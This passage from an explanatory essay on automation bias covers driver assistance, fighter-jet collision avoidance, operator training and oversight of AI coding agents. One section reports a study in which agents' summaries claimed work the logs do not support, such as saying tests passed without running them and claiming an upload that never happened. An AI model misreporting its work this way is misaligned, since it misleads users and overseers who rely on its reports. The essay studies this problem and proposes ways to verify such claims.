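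An average score can hide this effect. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points. People then accept 8 more correct recommendations and 2 more wrong ones. Their average score may well improve, although the explanations haven't helped anyone recognise an error. Anyone testing explanations should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

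The experiments on explanations in the 2023 review had mixed results. In one, visual explanations improved calibration. In another, explanations of individual predictions had no effect. In a third, explanations helped only with less reliable systems, and in a fourth, they helped less as the task became harder. Wischnewski and colleagues also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people shown more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

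Explanations seem most likely to help when an operator can compare them with something she already knows. If she can't check an explanation, it is just another output she has to trust. The skin-cancer system shows which parts of a photograph most influenced its prediction, and the researchers added an outline of the mole drawn by a human expert. If the influential parts lie outside the outline, even a lay user has a reason to doubt the prediction.

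### Names and advertising

Many people form their expectations of a system from its name or an advertisement before they see a manual. In March 2026, at a hearing on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB's chair showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. According to the Associated Press, the vice chair was concerned that carmakers mention some of these systems' difficulty detecting stationary vehicles only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read from cover to cover.

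Names can create similar expectations. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) asked more than 2,000 drivers about partial driving automation systems, giving them only the systems' names. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference.

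In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) introduced the same system to some people as "AutonoDrive" and to others as "DriveAssist", both invented names. People who heard it called AutonoDrive expected more of it. But their introduction also put more emphasis on the system's benefits, while the DriveAssist introduction put more on its limits, so the name alone may not have caused the difference.

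Both studies show that a company can create false expectations without misstating test results. Whoever approves the manual should therefore also review the name, advertisements and sales material, and compare what they imply with what the tests support. Neither study shows that a name changes how drivers behave after months with a car.

### Reports an AI agent writes about its own work

Developers can check a manual against test results before publishing it. But when an AI agent finishes a task, its user often reads a summary that the agent has just written and that nobody has checked against what the agent did.

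*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' summaries with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions with software developers. The software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, logs each action as it happens. On average, the summaries referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions.

That figure overstates the problem. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, each of which the researchers could match to only one action. Even an accurate summary of that length could therefore cover at most 7% of the actions. If an agent wrote that it had updated 12 files, that would count as mentioning one action. Few users would want to read about every file the agent opened. Still, the figure shows that a user can't work out from the summary alone what the agent did.

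Claims without any supporting action are more worrying. The researchers checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found no action in the log to support 63 of them. The share for all claims may be quite different, but some of the examples are serious. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another claimed to have uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no command to do so.

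Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Their measure, the summary's overlap with the plan minus its overlap with the log, partly guarantees this result. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the summary can't overlap more with the plan than with the log. Still, when agents departed furthest, their summaries resembled the abandoned plan more than the work, so users have good reason to check that planned steps took place.

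Self-reports are weak evidence mainly because the fault that causes a mistake can also cause a claim of success. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks correctly and reports success on all of those, but also on 80% of the tasks it gets wrong. A report of success then raises the chance that a task was done correctly from 95% to only 96%. A pass from a separate check that accepts all correct work and catches 90% of failures would raise it from 95% to 99.5%.

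With an independent log, operators can check whether an agent ran a test or uploaded a file without relying on the agent's own report. The log is less useful for checking claims about results, because a record of commands does not show that a bug is fixed unless the agent did something to confirm it. A single logged command can also start a script that performs hundreds of further actions. To remain independent, the log has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

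A full log alone doesn't help users much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. A new interface for finding errors increased people's confidence more than their accuracy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking results that have no such action, such as a claim that all tests pass when no test run supports it.

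### How fighter pilots came to accept an automatic rescue

The US Air Force had to overcome a lack of trust when it developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) for the F-16 fighter. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Its main purpose is to save pilots who no longer know which way is up or have lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

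According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, development began in 1983 or earlier and the system met fierce resistance from pilots. They could also switch it off. The designers had three priorities, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list in order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
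2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid hitting the ground.

Avoiding the ground comes last because the system can't save a pilot who has switched it off. If the risk of a crash were the same throughout all flying, a system that prevented 98% of crashes when switched on, but annoyed pilots so much that they used it for only half their flying, would prevent 49% of crashes overall. A system that prevented 90% when switched on and stayed on for 95% of flying would prevent about 86%.

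The Air Force tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", which is the time between the moment when pilots no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

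Earlier designers had based interventions on height above the ground instead of time to impact. At 500 feet, an aircraft descending at 500 feet per second is one second from impact, while one descending at 100 feet per second has five seconds left. Intervening at that height might be too late for the first pilot and annoyingly early for the second.

Pilots can also see when the system is about to intervene. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view, move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. The system then recovers the aircraft with a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, similar to what pilots learn in training.

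Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided needless activations. The pilots also mentioned its reliability in flight tests, the marks on the display and the familiar manoeuvre. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute its success partly to how well the engineers' culture fitted the test pilots' culture.

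Test pilots who helped evaluate a system may be easier to convince than pilots who receive it later, so the interviews with Air Force F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) are a useful addition. In the first year of the study, the researchers asked pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. Such interviews can show why pilots say they trust a system, but not how much each design choice contributed to that trust.

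Pilots could also see that the system worked. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the first F-16 the system saved, over Syria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports another case, in which the system rolled an aircraft upright and recovered it after a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a later total of 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

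These cases are strong evidence that the system can prevent crashes, since an unconscious pilot heading for the ground is unlikely to survive without it. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that happened despite the system. The cases also don't show how often it activated needlessly.

The system's success could eventually lead pilots to trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, or use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. The design goal is to prevent 98% of crashes. If the system achieved that, pilots would have to get into situations that would otherwise end in a crash 50 times as often to cancel out the benefit. But the goal is based on past accidents, in which pilots were not counting on an automatic rescue.

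## How to train operators and design checks they will carry out

Operators can know that a system fails at night and still not check it then. Training can turn that knowledge into a habit of checking, but only if they can do the check and have a reason to.

### Practice with failures

Operators learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, which disappeared after 10 seconds.

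The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half the students saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the other half saw it work perfectly. Everyone then worked with it for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training.

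When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the second had learned in training. In a real plant that first failure could cause an accident, so there is good reason to stage it in a simulator.

The training did not help when the aid made a different kind of error. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had seen failures in training did no better than the others. Their training had included missed alarms but never a wrong diagnosis. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, but about a fifth had opened them all and still followed it.

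In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) did the reverse and had the aid give some students false diagnoses during training. These students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they did no more checking while the aid reported no fault, so they were no better prepared for a missed alarm. A training course therefore needs at least one example of each way the system can fail.

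These experiments had about two dozen participants each, and in the 2008 experiment participants were tested straight after training, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. This is encouraging for training, but staged failures could also make operators too suspicious, so operators who have just seen an aid miss two faults in ten need to know how often it misses them in service.

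General courses about AI seem to offer less protection. Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group's average accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the first. Patel attributes the gap to automation bias, but some of it may be because the second group received fewer correct suggestions. Separating these effects would require a third group working without AI. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows only that the training was not enough.

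The experiments with staged failures show that training can make some errors much rarer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and they may indeed be unable to eliminate it.

### Cadets and the public

Training that lasts much longer than a laboratory session might do more. In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025 and came from a compulsory course where all 529 students were invited. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

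Participants saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

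The cadets also took testing into account. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing tests. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Developers would hope that operators use verification as the cadets did, by giving more weight to a well-tested system.

These results don't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public sample in many other ways. For example, 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and the cadets answered three years later, when AI chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think the delay matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on technology, but how people treat an AI's advice may well have changed in that time.

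Skill at the task is an even more likely explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer when an adviser disagrees. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. A better test would give the training to a random half of the cadets, then test everyone.

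They also report that cadets and the public were equally prone to reject good advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because they count every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept their first answer. For the cadets, that was 229 of 516 trials. Only about 258 of the 516 can have contained correct advice, and cadets usually recognised the aircraft unaided, so the AI probably agreed with them in many of the 229. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the cadets reject good advice too often.

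### When a check is worth its cost

Even a well-trained operator has to decide which outputs to check. For her, a check pays when

probability of error × loss from an error × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of its outputs, each error costs the operator $500, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check is then worth 0.02 × $500 × 0.8 = $8. If a check takes $5 worth of the operator's time, she should do it. If the developers then reduce the error rate to 0.5%, each check is worth only $2, and a reasonable operator stops checking. The error rate at which checking breaks even is 1.25%.

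By this standard she hasn't become complacent, because she is responding correctly to a better system. Her total cost per output also falls. Before, she spent $5 on each check and lost an average of $2 to the errors she missed. Now she spends nothing on checks and loses an average of $2.50 to errors.

Other people may bear most of the loss from an error. When the operator checked everything, 2% of outputs were wrong and she missed a fifth of those, so errors in 0.4% of outputs got past her. Now she checks nothing, and errors in 0.5% of outputs get past her. Patients or other road users are therefore slightly worse off, although the system makes only a quarter as many errors. If each error costs a patient $5,000 on top of the operator's $500, a check is worth 0.005 × 5,500 × 0.8 = $22, more than four times its cost. The operator skips it because only $500 of the loss falls on her.

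Reminding operators that they are responsible may not make them check much more. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl, Fleiß and colleagues tested 93 people on hiring decisions supported by an AI system. In the first task, people told that the system could make errors clicked on detailed information an average of 22 times. People told that they were responsible for the decision did so 14.5 times, and a control group 12.5 times. The numbers varied so much within each group that the small difference between the last two groups is probably not meaningful.

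An organisation can instead change the other terms of the rule. If it cuts the cost of a check from $5 to $1.50, checking pays again at an error rate of 0.5%, even for an operator who counts only her own losses. It can also direct her to the outputs most likely to be wrong. If a fifth of the outputs contain four-fifths of the errors, the error rate in that fifth is 2% and each check there is worth $8 again. Where others bear the loss, the organisation may have to require checks, allow paid time for them and record whether operators do them.

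### Easier checks

Hard checks take more effort and catch fewer errors. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies in which people could have verified the automation and done the task themselves. They found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Many researchers had thought the bias occurred only when people had several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental effort that such decisions take.

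The evidence has gaps, since only six of the studies were in health care and few tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports an experiment, found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often people made automation-bias errors. A complex task can still be easy to check. For example, it is easy to see whether a route through a city ends at the right address, even if the route was hard to find. Designers should therefore focus on making checks easier, by showing the evidence beside the output or comparing two independent readings automatically.

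The prescribing study also reports that earlier attempts to make people verify more had little success. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about designs that make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

One such design makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

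Users who dislike a forced pause will look for a way around it, such as typing any answer to reveal the AI's. The pause also slows them down on every correct output. It makes most sense for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as deleting a database or giving a high-risk drug, where the loss in the checking rule is large.

### Why a second checker may add little

Two people who check independently and each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is worse than one careful person catching 80% alone. The second check helps only if each person still catches more than about 55%.

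The checking rule explains why two people checking the same outputs might relax. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the first person catches 80% of the errors, only 0.4% of the outputs that reach the second person are wrong. If the second person also catches 80% of errors, and a missed error still loses $500, the second check is worth 0.004 × $500 × 0.8 = $1.60, so there is little reason to spend $5 on it. The first person may reason the same way about the second.

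In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flying task. The crews were as prone as individuals to omission and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

An organisation that wants two checks should keep them separate. Each person can record an answer before seeing the other's, or the two can check different things, so that neither can assume the other has done the work. The organisation could insert errors deliberately to test whether both people are still checking.

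### Checking as a habit

Some operators build checks into their routine instead of deciding each time whether to check. For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline. Several said they called out each change of automation mode so that the other pilot would look too. One ran through a list of six items, including time, throttles and track, whenever the aircraft changed course, speed or altitude. Others worked out arrival times and fuel use by traditional methods and compared them with the computer's figures.

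Most of these checks follow an event the pilot cannot miss, such as pressing a button or passing a waypoint, so they are easier to keep up than a general instruction to stay alert. They also direct attention to mode changes, which pilots named as a frequent source of error. If a check is spoken, the other pilot also notices when it is skipped.

Some pilots in Bhana's survey deliberately mistrusted the automation, and one treated it like "a bad copilot". About 85% flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, partly to keep up their skills. Bhana concludes from these self-reports that the pilots had good habits for dealing with automation. However, one pilot who assesses colleagues in flight said that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data. The survey didn't test whether the pilots' habits helped them catch failures. Many pilots said they had developed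 these habits without help from airline training, so an airline can't assume that every pilot has them.

Checking may not require distrust. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, July 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users about how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. About two-thirds said they double-checked. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

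That result is uncertain, partly because five people gave the same answer to every question on the rating scales, which suggests they weren't paying attention. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, still not statistically significant but in the expected direction. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, which tends to weaken correlations. Most participants were students, and people may say they check more than they do. The study makes it unlikely that trust strongly discourages these users from checking, but a modest effect is still possible.

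Participants most often said they always verified facts (68%), followed by numbers (52%) and creative ideas (37%). This pattern makes sense whatever their general level of trust, because a wrong date in an essay does harm and is easy to look up, while a bad story idea is obvious and harmless. An employer could therefore teach staff which kinds of output always need checking, without trying to reduce their trust in the system.

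### Approving what an AI agent does

A check can also become so habitual that it stops working. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show overreliance.

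How often people stop a dangerous command is more informative. Hyrax, a software site, reports that testers in Anthropic's data caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which relies on this classifier, the default for several of its subscription plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, since it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A fair comparison would include how many safe commands the classifier blocks. Testers may also be less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Even so, users would be wrong to feel protected by a check that catches one dangerous command in seven.

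Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. The rejection rates alone can't establish that, because plans may need changing more often than commands, but the checking rule makes it plausible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would do $1,000 of damage. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves about 14 cents per request on average, but ten seconds of reading costs her 17 cents if her time is worth $60 an hour. If a bad plan would waste half an hour of her time, rejecting 39% of plans saves her nearly $12 per plan.

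An agent should therefore ask users a few important questions rather than hundreds of trivial ones. It could ask them to approve its plan and any action that is hard to undo, and leave routine commands to the classifier. Users would then have more reason to read each request, because it would be more likely to matter.

Experienced users seem to move by themselves from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's early 2026 finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, the share rises above 40% among users with 750 or more sessions, who also interrupt the agent about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

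These users may be switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which could be a better use of their attention. But manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may just reflect users learning to change a setting, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the start. More interruptions also don't show that users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### When people cannot keep watching

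Some systems need constant attention, which operators can't sustain through habits triggered by occasional events. Bhana notes that vigilance starts to decline after about five minutes. A driver using partial driving automation may have to stay alert for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive by alerting them when a camera shows that they have looked away for too long. How well this works depends on how the system measures time spent looking away. BlueCruise's 5-second limit applies only to unbroken looks away, so a brief glance at the road restarts the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for 4.9 seconds and then glances up for 0.4 seconds will never get an alert, despite looking away 92% of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 540 feet during each look at the screen.

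A system can close this gap by adding up all the time spent looking away. If it gives an alert after a total of 10 seconds in any 30, the same driver gets one in just under 11 seconds. The system can also ignore glances at the road that are too short for the driver to take in a hazard. This system will give more alerts, including some to drivers who are only checking their mirrors, so designers have to test whether drivers accept the extra alerts or switch the automation off.

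An alert also has to change what the driver does. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last 30 seconds before the crash and went back to his screen after each one. The system could respond more firmly by slowing the car after repeated alerts and disabling the automation for the rest of the trip. This would still depend on what the camera can detect, and a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking ahead expects to act or is leaving that to the car.

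The organisation can instead restrict the system to conditions it can handle, so that safety depends less on anyone watching. In the earlier example, the operator missed 8 failures per 1,000 outputs by day and 80 at night. If she makes 30 errors per 1,000 when she does the work herself, she should use the system by day and work by hand at night. More generally, the organisation should disable a system wherever the failures its operators miss would do more harm than the mistakes they would make doing the work themselves.

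Like feedback on misplaced trust, a restriction works only when the limit depends on something the system can measure, such as the car's speed, its position on a map or darkness. The car's maker also has to consider what drivers will do instead. The restriction helps if they drive manually and watch the road, but it may not if they switch to ordinary cruise control and keep looking at their phones.

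### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Cars fall largely outside Article 14 because separate EU rules on vehicle approval cover them.

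Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could therefore warn its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and still have nobody who notices a failure. All of Bahner's students knew that the aid could fail, but 80% of those who had only been warned about it missed its first failure. To show that its oversight is effective, a company would need to test it with realistic failures.

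For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separation matters because the second check adds little if the second person sees that the first has already confirmed the match.

Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings are more specific about drivers. Under the scheme introduced in January 2026, a car earns points for detecting both a single look away of 3 seconds or more and repeated shorter looks that add up to 10 seconds in 30. It can earn more for coming to a controlled stop when the driver no longer responds. A system that counts only unbroken looks of 5 seconds, as BlueCruise did in the two crashes, would meet neither threshold.
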